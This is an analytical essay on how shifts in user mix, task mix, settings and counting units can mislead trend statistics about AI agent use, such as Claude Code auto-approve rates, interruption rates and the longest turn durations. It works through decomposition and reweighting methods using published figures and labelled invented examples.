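Some users probably did change. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so anyone using full auto-approve had to turn it on, though they could have done so in their first session. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to match existing preferences. It also suggested that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Later in 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an alternative to manual review, the default on most plans. People who joined after that never had to switch away from manual approval, so their curve may look quite different.

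Anthropic could settle whether selection explains the curve by taking only the users who eventually reached 750 sessions and plotting their auto-approve rate from their first session onward. If these users already auto-approved about 40% of their first 50 sessions, the published curve mostly reflects who becomes a heavy user. A starting rate near 20% would mean that their behavior changed over time.

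Barbosa and colleagues made plots of this kind for Reddit. The average number of posts per user seemed to rise with tenure, but when they split each cohort by how long people stayed, they found that those who stayed longest had posted more from the start. The apparent rise came from less active users leaving. In contrast, the same split showed that comments did become longer over time, both among people who soon left and among those who stayed.

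Plotting a separate line for each signup month would help to distinguish the effect of experience from that of the date. If people who joined in September and November both start to auto-approve more after about 200 sessions, experience is the likelier cause. If both groups change in the week of a model release, the new model is the likelier cause. A smooth, steady rise in both groups would be consistent with either explanation.

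### Success rates on Claude.ai

Anthropic's Economic Index raises similar questions about whether people get better at using a chat assistant. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 5–12 to compare Claude.ai users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded.

| Comparison | Extra success among longer-standing users |
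|---|---|
| No controls | about 5 points |
| Within the same tasks | about 3 points |
| Also controlling for model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

Longer-standing users have a success rate 5 points higher than newer users, partly because they bring more of the tasks that tend to succeed. Comparing users within narrow task categories, such as corporate financial analysis for a specific company, reduces the gap to 3 points. The remaining gap is consistent with learning by doing, which Anthropic considered an intriguing possibility.

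Anthropic also described two alternative explanations. Early adopters may be more technical than later ones, and the data leave out people who signed up long ago and then quit, perhaps because Claude didn't help them much. Anthropic argued that the regressions rule out simple versions of these explanations, such as long-time users bringing different tasks. But two people who ask for the same financial analysis can still differ in skill, and may have done so before either signed up.

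Because all the conversations come from a single week, tenure and signup date are the same variable. Calendar time can't explain the gap, but controlling for task, model or country can't separate the effect of six months of practice from whatever was distinctive about people who joined six months earlier. In the notation above, the data identify only $\alpha - \gamma$.

The differences in tasks by tenure suggest that $\gamma$ matters. Users with the longest average tenure were doing things like AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the shortest were writing haikus and checking sports scores. Using a chatbot for half a year is unlikely to turn someone into an AI researcher. However, the controls may hide some learning, because choosing tasks and models is partly a skill that users pick up, and comparing users within the same tasks removes its effect.

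People who had used Claude.ai for longer were also less likely to hand over a whole task in a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude. Experienced Claude Code users, by contrast, gave the agent more freedom. The products and the measures of tenure differ, so neither result reliably shows how people's use of AI in general changes with experience.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 people to their recent usage and found that those who delegated more were more optimistic about their careers. To check whether enthusiasm for AI explained this, Anthropic controlled for tenure (time since signup), on the grounds that it distinguishes early from later adopters. The result barely changed. In March, Anthropic had suggested that tenure might instead measure skill gained through practice, and data from a single point in time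 are compatible with both interpretations.

### Later studies that follow adopters

Several studies from the second half of 2026 follow the same organizations or people over time. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) groups the companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise by the quarter in which they adopted it. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold overall and about fourfold among companies that had adopted it by June. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the growth, and new customers for the rest.

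Usage began growing faster in every cohort at the same time, in early 2026. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that something had affected customers broadly, since companies at different stages of adoption would not otherwise have accelerated together. This inference relies only on a change in the growth rate, so it avoids the identification problem. But it doesn't show what caused the change, or how much of the earlier, steadier growth came from companies gaining experience.

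The cohorts also group companies rather than people, so a company that gives the product to four times as many employees can produce four times as much text without any employee using it more. Separating growth in the number of users from growth in use per employee would require a second cohort table that groups employees by when they first used the product. Almost all of this usage was ordinary chat, so the results may not carry over to agents.

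*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But their output might have risen over that period anyway, so an analyst would need to compare them with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted the tools.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, and compared each engineer's output in weeks of heavier and lighter use. Use goes up and down from week to week, while tenure and the date only increase, so this design is less vulnerable to the identification problem. But a busy week can raise both an engineer's use of the agent and the number of code changes they finish, even if the agent doesn't help.

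The most striking Codex trend still has no breakdown by signup cohort. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each request would take an experienced human without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. They suggested that better models and more experienced users could both have contributed. The share would also rise if people sent more requests, because each one is another chance to cross the eight-hour threshold.

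Codex grew too quickly for existing users taking on bigger tasks to fully explain the rise in the share of users sending eight-hour tasks. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. If this sample grew as quickly, fewer than one in five of the users active in May were already using Codex at the start of the year. Even if all of them had sent an eight-hour task, at least 7% of the newcomers must have sent one too, more than three times the share among all users in December.

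A cohort table would narrow the possibilities further. If the share of people who send an eight-hour task in their first month rose from one signup cohort to the next, longer experience with Codex could not be the reason, since all of them would be in their first month. The remaining explanations would be better models, a change in who was joining, and experience with other agents.

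## Changes in tasks, settings and what is counted

Suppose a coding agent's existing users start giving it larger jobs, which they have always auto-approved more often than small ones. Their auto-approve rate will rise. An analyst who groups sessions by user will classify the rise as a within-group change, while one who groups them by job size will classify it as a composition effect.

In the following invented example, existing users run 1,000 sessions in each of two periods, and newcomers add another 1,000 in the second. Everyone auto-approves 20% of small tasks and 50% of large ones in both periods.

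| | Small tasks | Large tasks | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users, before | 800 | 200 | 26% |
| Existing users, after | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| Newcomers, after | 900 | 100 | 23% |
| All sessions, after | 1,400 | 600 | 29% |

The overall rate rises 3 points, from 26% to 29%. Large tasks grow from 20% to 30% of sessions, and their rate is 30 points higher than that of small tasks. Grouping by task therefore gives a composition effect of $0.10 \times 30 = +3$ points and no within-group change. Grouping by user, with the Melitz and Polanec formula, gives +9 points for existing users and $0.5 \times (23 - 35) = -6$ points for newcomers.

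Both results are correct. Nobody has changed how they supervise a task of a given size, yet existing users now let the agent run without approval in 35% of their sessions, up from 26%. An analyst with both user and task data can report three parts without having to decide whether choosing a bigger job counts as behavior: −6 points from newcomers, +9 from existing users' choice of tasks, and zero from their approval habits on a given task. A designer who wants to know whether people trust the agent more would look at the third part. Someone estimating how much existing users' agents do without approval needs the sum of the second and third.

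### Which groups to choose

A grouping can reveal a composition effect only if the groups have different rates. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They asked how much autonomy developers gave coding agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning.

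Wu and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each developer and each activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The square roots of these figures imply that the typical difference between developers was about 3.6 times that between activities. A change in who uses an agent can therefore move average autonomy much further than a similar-sized change in what they use it for. Even if 10% of all work moved from planning to testing, the two activities that differ most in autonomy, the share of work with high autonomy would rise by only about 2 percentage points.

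This favors grouping by user first, but less strongly than those percentages suggest. The ratings are self-reported, so developers who interpret the scale differently will seem to grant different amounts of autonomy. In addition, Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which would keep the autonomy a developer grants similar across activities, whatever the developer preferred.

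An activity such as testing can range from checking one function to rewriting an entire test suite. On its API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for tasks of minimal complexity and 67% for tasks of high complexity. Grouping tasks by complexity may therefore be more useful than grouping them by activity.

Differences in developers' overall levels and activities' averages leave 70.3% of the variance in the survey unexplained. Some of it is measurement error, but some may come from developers trusting agents with different activities. If one developer delegates testing and another delegates documentation, only groups that combine user and activity will capture the difference, and such groups quickly become small. Newcomers also have no earlier rate, so comparing them with existing users still requires some other characteristic, such as profession.

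### Task mix in Claude Code

In a June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude assign each session to whichever of nine kinds of work best described its purpose. Anthropic estimated each session's value by asking what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and it recommends using the estimates only to compare tasks with one another over time.

| | Share of sessions, October 2025 | Share of sessions, April 2026 | Rise in average value |
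|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 33% | 19% | 32% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| Writing documents and analyzing data | about 10% | about 20% | – |
| All sessions | 100% | 100% | 27% |

Building new software accounted for 25% of sessions over the whole period, and its average value rose by 43%.

If the kinds of work without a published increase also gained at least 32% in value, the change in mix must have lowered the average, which rose by only 27%. At October's values, April's mix would then have been worth at most $1.27 / 1.32$, or 96%, of October's mix. If the change in mix had no effect, the other kinds of work must have gained much less than 32%. They would have gained only about 3% if all kinds of work had the same average value in October and building was already 25% of sessions. Anthropic says that value rose in almost every kind of work, which is consistent with either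 case.

To choose between them, an analyst would need the average value of each kind of work in October and April, and its share of sessions. Percentage increases don't show whether a session spent fixing code was worth more or less than one spent writing a report. If fixing code was low-value work, its decline raised the overall average, and the kinds of work without a published increase must have gained even less than 3%.

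A complete table by task still wouldn't show whether existing users had changed their behavior. Newcomers could explain the whole decline in fixing. If existing users still spent 33% of their sessions on fixing and newcomers spent 10%, newcomers would have to run 61% of April's sessions to bring the overall share down to 19%. That is possible for a product whose weekly users doubled in the first six weeks of the year. The fastest-growing occupations outside software were management, sales and law, and people in those jobs may have more use for documents than for debugging. But existing users may also have needed fewer debugging sessions as the models improved. Or the agent may have begun to fix more errors within the session that built the code, and that session would be labeled only as "building".

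Tracking the same people over time would help, but this sample averages only 1.7 sessions per person, so few people could appear often enough at both the start and the end of the period. The study also leaves out sessions in third-party code editors and "headless" use, where someone runs a single prompt without a conversation, often from an automated pipeline. A team that automated its debugging this way would drop out of the count of fixing sessions even though it did as much debugging as before. Anthropic describes the excluded non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity.

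Anthropic controlled for task mix when it compared users with different levels of expertise. For success rates, it compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. Novice sessions ended in verified success (judged successful and backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

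The regression for actions per prompt controlled for kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. Each step up the five-level expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds over four steps to 41% more in expert sessions than in novice ones. The raw figures are twelve actions for experts and five for novices, a 140% difference, so much of the raw gap is associated with differences in the work, the occupation or the model.

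Experts may attempt more valuable work because of their expertise, and controlling for value removes that part of its effect, so the smaller figure isn't necessarily the better one. The controlled gap describes how experts and novices differ on similar work, while the raw gap describes how their sessions differ in practice. Neither comparison follows the same person as they gain expertise. Claude also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

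### Coursework, personal use and autonomy on Claude.ai

Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Because shares add up to 100%, the fall in coursework alone would raise the shares of personal use and work. If the ratio of personal use to work had stayed at its November level, personal use would still have reached 38%. Only about 4 points of the 7-point rise therefore reflect growth in personal use relative to work.

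The school calendar explains some of the fall in coursework. According to Anthropic, coursework fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where school was in session. If it would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, the break accounts for about 2 points of the overall 7-point fall.

Newcomers are a less convincing explanation for the rest of the drop in coursework's share, even though Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users during the sample week. According to tables transcribed in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), coursework made up 14.1% of conversations for people who had signed up within the past six months and 10.8% for everyone else. More users like them would have raised the share. The newest users could have lowered it only if they differed sharply from the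 others who joined in those six months.

Claude rates each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much autonomy the user gives it. The average also rose, from 3.38 to 3.41, the trade publication PPC Land reported. Before rounding, the change was closer to 0.02, equivalent to Claude rating one conversation in 50 a point higher. The rise is tiny, though statistically significant in such a large sample.

Signups were growing at the time, but newer users could explain the whole rise in average autonomy only if nearly every conversation in November came from longer-standing users and nearly every one in February from newer users. Business Data Solutions gives average autonomy as 3.42 for newer users and 3.40 for longer-standing ones, a gap only about as large as the rise itself.

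The February mix was far less extreme than that. Newer users had about half of the conversations, judging by how each group's shares of work, personal use and coursework compare with the overall shares. Even if they had been absent in November, their arrival would have added only about 0.01 points. A more realistic increase of 10 percentage points in their share would have added 0.002 points.

New arrivals could still explain the rise, because "newer users" covers everyone from the first day to the sixth month. Suppose people who joined after November had a quarter of February's conversations. They could account for the whole rise if they averaged about 3.47 and everyone else about 3.39. Users who had joined three to six months earlier would then average about 3.37, below both the newest and the longest-standing users, so autonomy would have to fall and then rise again with tenure. Nothing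 rules that out, but it is a strange pattern to assume just to keep the explanation.

Newer users also handed over a whole task in a single instruction more often than longer-standing users, in 38.1% of conversations compared with 29.4%. Most automated conversations are handovers of this kind, so if the growing number of newer users had been the main influence, the automated share should have risen, but it fell from 45% to 44%. Something else was also affecting the averages, perhaps the new model that Anthropic released that week or a change in tasks.

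### Work that moves between products

One change in tasks came from coding work leaving Claude.ai. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of usage for computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on Anthropic's API, whose traffic includes Claude Code.

A person who has ten coding conversations and ten personal ones on Claude.ai each week might move the coding to Claude Code. Personal use would then rise from 50% to 100% of their Claude.ai conversations. An analysis that follows the same users within Claude.ai would record a large within-user change, and a separate analysis of Claude Code would count a new user, even though the person is doing the same work. A company would have to link accounts across its products to recognize this.

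Such moves can also change how much autonomy people give agents. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on the five-point scale. Anthropic attributed about two thirds of the gap (0.25 points) to people delegating more on the same tasks, and the remaining 0.12 points to Claude Code producing a different mix of outputs.

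The difference in delegation is clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Claude Code users relied much more on Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Sonnet. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

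However, that comparison doesn't hold the person fixed. People who write blog posts in a coding tool may be the ones who delegate most wherever they work. Comparing the same person's blog posts in both products would separate the two explanations.

Whatever its cause, the gap is large enough to affect a pooled trend. If 6% of all conversations moved from chat to Claude Code and took on the average autonomy there, average autonomy across both products would rise by about 0.02 points, as much as the whole rise on Claude.ai between November and February.

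### Interruptions under each approval setting

Because people who approve each action in advance rarely need to interrupt, the overall interruption rate depends on how many turns run under each setting:

$$I = (1 - a)\, i_M + a\, i_A,$$

where $a$ is the share of turns on auto-approve, and $i_M$ and $i_A$ are the interruption rates under manual approval and auto-approve.

Anthropic's curves by experience, in which interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns and auto-approval from roughly 20% to over 40% of sessions, don't give an interruption rate for each setting. Suppose that turns divide between the settings in the same proportions as sessions, 20% and 40%. Then both of these invented splits fit the published rates:

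| | New users, manual | New users, auto-approve | Experienced users, manual | Experienced users, auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the settings differ | 1% | 21% | 1% | 21% |
| Habits differ too | 4% | 9% | 7% | 12% |

In the top row, the whole four-point rise comes from a change in the mix of settings. In the bottom row, Kitagawa's formula gives 1 point for the change in mix and 3 points for more frequent interruptions within each setting. The top row's figures are possible only if users interrupt more than a fifth of their auto-approved turns and almost none of the others. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so the change in mix probably explains only part of the rise. Anthropic could check this by publishing four interruption rates and the number of turns used to calculate each.

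Even the top row doesn't mean that the population changed, because users turn on auto-approve themselves unless the company has changed the default. A decomposition should therefore list shifts between settings separately from the arrival of new people.

Developers in the manual group also differ in how closely they review actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to skip close review more often. If the less careful developers switch to auto-approve first, those still approving manually will be more careful reviewers on average, even though none of them has changed how they review.

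Task difficulty may also rise with experience, which complicates the split further because Anthropic found that users interrupt more often on complex tasks. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A faster model could therefore lower the interruption rate even if people supervised it as closely as before.

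### Users, sessions, turns and tool calls

An analyst chooses what to count before dividing usage into groups. In this example, 20% of new users' usage and 40% of experienced users' usage runs on auto-approve, whichever unit the analyst counts. New users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain twelve, as in Anthropic's novice and expert sessions. The other numbers are invented.

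| Unit | New users | Experienced users | Overall auto-approve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 20 | 24% |
| Sessions | 400 | 400 | 30% |
| Turns | 1,600 | 2,400 | 32% |
| Tool calls | 8,000 | 28,800 | 35.7% |

The overall rate is 24% when counting users, which describes the typical person, and 35.7% when counting tool calls, which describes the typical action. The second rate is higher because experienced users run more sessions each, with more turns per session and more tool calls per turn. A company that switched from counting users to counting tool calls halfway through a series would create an 11.7-point rise.

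A trend can also depend on the unit counted, even if the company never switches units. Suppose a new model doubles the number of tool calls in each of the experienced users' turns, and nobody changes a setting. The rate per tool call rises from 35.7% to 37.6%, while the rates per user, session and turn stay the same.

Interruption rates have a similar problem. If a user interrupts once every ten sessions and each session has four turns, the rate is 2.5% of turns. If a better model finishes each session in one long turn and the user still interrupts once every ten sessions, the rate becomes 10%. An analyst looking only at turns would report that interruptions had quadrupled.

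Comparisons are also harder when products divide work differently. Claude Code breaks a coding job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classification treats as distinct tasks. A job that counted as one conversation on Claude.ai can therefore count as several tasks when it moves to the API. This difference in counting may explain some of coding's growing share of API traffic.

The apparent risk from rare, consequential actions can depend on the unit used to count them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent makes 200 reversible edits and then sends one email in each session, 0.5% of its tool calls are irreversible, but every session ends in an irreversible action. If a more efficient model needs only 50 edits, the rate per tool call rises to 2%, though customers receive the same number of emails.

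## Percentiles and the longest agent runs

The headline figure in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Kitagawa's formula can't split a change in this figure into population change and behavior change, because the overall percentile isn't a weighted average of the group percentiles.

Suppose the 99.9th percentile of turn length is 10 minutes for new users and 60 minutes for experienced users, and each group runs half of all turns. The two percentiles average 35 minutes, but the 99.9th percentile of all turns depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. A common assumption is a power-law tail, in which the share of turns longer than $y$ is proportional to $y^{-\alpha}$. Turns over an hour are then a quarter as common as turns over half an hour if $\alpha$ is 2, and a sixteenth as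 common if $\alpha$ is 4.

The overall 99.9th percentile is the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds when both groups count together. With an exponent of 2, it solves

$$0.5 \times 0.001 \left(\frac{10}{y}\right)^2 + 0.5 \times 0.001 \left(\frac{60}{y}\right)^2 = 0.001,$$

which gives about 43 minutes. With an exponent of 4, it would be about 50. Both are well above 35 because experienced users run nearly all of the very long turns.

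However, the left side of the equation is a weighted average. The share of turns over any fixed length is $R = \sum_g s_g r_g$, so Kitagawa's formula can split a change in that share into a composition effect and a within-group effect. Suppose that experienced users' 99.9th percentile was 50 minutes in an earlier period, when each group ran half of the turns, and that new users now run 80%. With an exponent of 2, the overall percentile has fallen from 36 minutes to 28, although neither group's percentile has fallen. The number of turns over 45 minutes has fallen from 64.2 to 39.5 per 100,000, with a composition effect of −43.7 and a within-group effect of +19.0.

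### The rise and fall in Claude Code

Anthropic plotted the 99.9th percentile as a seven-day rolling average. It rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The study also gives an undated figure of about 42 minutes, which is probably the February level. Meanwhile, nearly every percentile below the 99th, including the median, was relatively stable.

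Anthropic suggested that the longest turns had grown because heavy users were learning to trust the agent, people were trying more ambitious tasks and the product was improving. It doubted that more capable models were the only cause, partly because their length rose smoothly across model releases.

The whole rise would have occurred if the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted over 25 minutes in October, had lasted over 45 minutes instead and the other 99.9% had not changed.

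A change in the mix of users could also have produced the increase. With an exponent of 2, turns over any given long duration must have become $(45/25)^2$, or 3.2, times as common. If a single group ran all of these turns and its habits stayed the same, its share of usage must have more than tripled, or grown tenfold with an exponent of 4. Such growth would be hard for a large group, but a small one, such as people who leave agents running overnight, could go from 0.5% to 1.6% of turns without visibly changing the median.

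Anthropic suggested two possible causes for the decline. The user base had doubled, and people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work tasks. Anthropic thought a combination of these and other factors was most likely.

### How newcomers dilute the tail

Suppose that newcomers double the number of turns and add no very long ones:

| | Before | After |
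|---|---|---|
| All turns | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Turns over 45 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9th percentile, exponent 2 | 45 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 99.9th percentile, exponent 4 | 45 minutes | 38 minutes |

The longest 0.1% of turns now consists of 2,000 turns, all from the old users, so the new 99.9th percentile equals the old users' 99.8th. In general, if newcomers supply a share $n$ of the turns and none of the very long ones, the 99.9th percentile falls from 45 minutes to $45\,(1-n)^{1/\alpha}$.

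The result doesn't depend much on the power law. Suppose durations are instead log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes. The 99.8th percentile is then about 34 minutes.

Dilution could easily explain the decline in Claude Code from 45 minutes to 42. Newcomers without very long turns would have to supply only 13% of turns if the exponent is 2, or 24% if it is 4. It is harder to explain why the figure didn't fall further when the number of users doubled.

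One possible reason is that doubling the number of users doesn't necessarily double the number of turns. If each newcomer ran a quarter as many turns as an existing user, newcomers would account for 20% of all turns, and the percentile would fall to 40 minutes with an exponent of 2 or 43 minutes with an exponent of 4. Users returning from vacation may also have resumed running long turns.

Existing users' longest turns may also have kept getting longer. If the number of turns doubled, newcomers ran no long ones, and the overall 99.9th percentile was 42 minutes, then existing users' own 99.9th percentile must have reached 59 minutes with an exponent of 2, or 50 minutes with an exponent of 4. In that case, existing users would have been letting the agent run longer even though the published figure fell.

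Anthropic could check this by following people who were active in both December and February. If their 99.9th percentile also fell, newcomers can't fully explain the drop, and the switch from hobby projects to work becomes a more likely cause.

### Reweighting the later turns

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux introduced a method in 1996 that holds the mix fixed for a whole distribution. They used it on US wages. For agents, an analyst can give each later turn a weight so that the later sample has the earlier mix of users and tasks, then read any percentile from the weighted data:

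1. Pool the turns from both periods, along with characteristics such as the user's tenure, profession and country and the type of task.
2. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that estimates the probability $e(x)$ that a turn with characteristics $x$ comes from the earlier period.
3. Give each later turn the weight
$$w(x) = \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)} \times \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi},$$
where $\pi$ is the earlier period's share of the pooled turns.
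4. Sort the later turns by length and find the duration above which 0.1% of the total weight lies.

The within-group change is the difference between the earlier percentile and the reweighted one, and the composition effect is the difference between the reweighted percentile and the actual later one. When the only characteristic is a user's group, the weight is the group's earlier share divided by its later share. If new users go from 50% of turns to 80%, each of their later turns is weighted by 0.625 and each later turn by an experienced user by 2.5. In the example where the percentile fell from 36 minutes to 28, the reweighted percentile is 43 minutes, so the within-group change is +7 minutes and the composition effect is −15 minutes.

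The method needs individual records that include the same characteristics in both periods. It also relies on two assumptions, which Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux set out in *Decomposing Wage Distributions Using Recentered Influence Function Regressions* (2018).

The ignorability assumption is that people with the same recorded characteristics don't differ systematically between the periods in unrecorded ways. For example, a February beginner must be comparable to an October beginner with the same profession and type of task. If early adopters were bolder than later ones, the estimated change in behavior will wrongly include that difference.

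The overlap assumption requires that the kinds of people in each period also appear in the other. Firpo and colleagues considered it unrestrictive for changes in wages over time, but noted that it could fail in comparisons between men and women when only one sex holds certain jobs. It can also fail for a fast-growing agent. If sales managers use the agent in February but none did in October, their February turns get a weight of zero. The reweighted percentile then describes only the kinds of people who used the agent in October, and the sales managers' entire influence counts as composition. October's turns can't be reweighted to match February's mix, because none of them came from sales managers.

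Kinds of users who have become rare also cause problems. Suppose a group falls from 50% of turns to 2%, so each of its later turns has a weight of 25. In a sample of 100,000 later turns, the top 0.1% has a total weight of 100. If this group runs all of the very long turns, its four longest turns make up that weight and determine the 99.9th percentile.

### Regressions on influence functions

Reweighting gives a single composition effect for all the characteristics together, but a company may want to know how much of it comes from tenure and how much from tasks. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, showed how to separate these contributions with ordinary regression. They replace each observation with a number chosen so that the numbers average to the percentile.

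The number comes from the influence function, which measures how far a statistic moves when slightly more weight goes to one observation. Adding the statistic itself gives the recentered influence function. For a 99.9th percentile $q$, it is

$$\text{RIF}(y) = q + \frac{0.999 - \mathbf{1}\{y \le q\}}{f(q)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\}$ equals 1 for a turn no longer than $q$ and 0 for a longer one, and $f(q)$ is the density at $q$, meaning the share of turns per minute of duration there. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

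1. Compute the 99.9th percentile in the earlier period.
2. Estimate the density at that point from the number of turns with similar lengths.
3. Calculate the recentered influence function for every turn.
4. Regress these values on the characteristics of the user and the task.
5. Multiply each coefficient by the change in that characteristic's average between the periods. The result is its contribution to the composition effect.

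Using data on 266,956 American men from 1983–1985, Firpo and colleagues estimated that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of workers in unions would raise the median wage by about 3% and lower the 90th percentile by about 1%. The same change in mix can move two percentiles in opposite directions, so a stable median for agent turns doesn't rule out a composition effect on the longest turns.

The regression is accurate only for small changes in the mix. In the dilution example, suppose people like the newcomers already ran a tiny share of the earlier turns, and none of those turns was very long. With an exponent of 2, the regression predicts that the percentile will fall by 0.225 minutes for each percentage point their share of turns rises. When their share reaches 50%, it predicts about 34 minutes, and the true figure is 32. At 80%, it predicts 27 minutes, and the true figure is 20.

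Firpo and colleagues therefore recommended in 2018 that analysts first find the total composition effect by reweighting, then use regressions to divide it among the characteristics. They said analysts should always report the difference between the reweighting total and the sum of the regression contributions. This difference is an approximation error, and a large one suggests the division is unreliable.

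Dividing by the density makes the method especially weak in the extreme tail. With a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes and an exponent of 2, the formula assigns 22.5 to every turn up to 45 minutes and about 22,500 to every longer one. In a sample of 100,000 turns, only about 18 fall within two minutes of the percentile, so an estimate of the density could easily be off by a quarter. If the estimate is a quarter too low, every effect comes out a third too large. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that the approximation "depends crucially" on the estimated density. Firpo and colleagues pointed out that testing whether an effect is zero doesn't require the density, so an analyst may be able to show that tenure matters even when the size of its effect is very uncertain.

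People with no earlier turns are a problem here too, because the regression has no data to estimate a coefficient for them. The analyst must assume that they resemble someone else.

Even without any adjustment, a 99.9th percentile from 100,000 turns depends on the longest 100. If these turns are independent and the exponent is 2, the 95% confidence interval is about 45 minutes plus or minus 4. If 20 users each ran five of them, the margin grows to about 10 minutes, which is more than the total decline after January. Claude Code has far more than 100,000 turns, but small cohorts within it may not. The analyst can resample whole users, as in the bootstrap for rates, to see how much a few people affect the estimate.

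### What a stable median can show

Anthropic attributes the stable median to inexperienced newcomers holding it down. This implies that something else, such as growing experience, was pushing it up, but the published range of 40 to 55 seconds is too wide to show that upward pressure.

Suppose durations are log-normal within each group, with the same spread as in the log-normal example above. New users have a median of 38 seconds, experienced users have a median of 53, and each group runs half of the turns, so the overall median is 45. If new users' share of turns then rises to 80% and neither group's behavior changes, the overall median falls only to 41 seconds. That is still within the published range, so no offsetting change in behavior is needed to keep it there.

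If new users' median stayed at 38 seconds, experienced users' median would have to rise from 53 to 90 seconds to keep the overall median at exactly 45. Such a large change in ordinary turns should also have lengthened many turns well above the median, and user growth would have had to cancel that increase at nearly every percentile below the 99th. A simpler explanation is that most people's ordinary turns changed little, or that faster models offset more ambitious requests, as Anthropic also suggested.

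Newcomers may not have shorter turns. They approve more actions by hand, and if turn duration includes the time the agent waits for permission, manual approval makes their turns longer. In that case, their arrival could have raised the median.

### The fluctuating tail in SWE-chat

In the public logs of *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length was 55 minutes. That is higher than Anthropic's peak, although the median is less than half of Anthropic's. The 90th percentile is under a minute and a half, so a power law through the 90th and 99.9th percentiles would have an exponent of at most about 1.3. The tail probably gets steeper further out, but this suggests that an exponent of 2 is more realistic than 4, and that newcomers can lower the top percentiles considerably.

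Baumann and colleagues' plot over time gives little support to their claim that agents were working autonomously for longer, since they describe the median as relatively stable and the tail as fluctuating. The 55-minute figure doesn't show a trend either, because it pools the whole period from January to September.

Some fluctuation is inevitable in a dataset of about 229,000 prompts. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of sessions. If Claude Code's share of prompts is the same, only about 160 of its turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, or four or five a week on average. One developer starting a few overnight runs, or a new repository joining the sample, could change the weekly figure a lot.

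The two datasets may also measure long turns differently. Anthropic ends a turn when the agent stops to ask a question. In *SWE-chat*, a turn continues through such questions until the agent gives its final response. If the time spent waiting for an answer counts, a two-minute job could be recorded as an hour-long turn because the developer went to lunch. Such cases would hardly affect the median, but they could make up a substantial part of the top 0.1%.

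Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which also uses Claude Code data and focuses on the longest turns, uses a third definition of a turn: a sequence of command-line interactions bounded by human input. If approving an action counts as input, a long job with twenty approvals becomes many short turns, while the same job on auto-approve becomes one long turn. A user who switched to auto-approve would then seem to give the agent much longer tasks.

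### What companies should publish

Companies that report the longest turns should publish percentiles for each signup cohort in each month, along with the number of turns and users used to calculate them. If the October cohort's 99.9th percentile kept rising after mid-January while the overall figure fell, dilution would be the likely cause of the overall decline. Because people also leave each cohort, it would help to publish the same percentiles for those who were active throughout.

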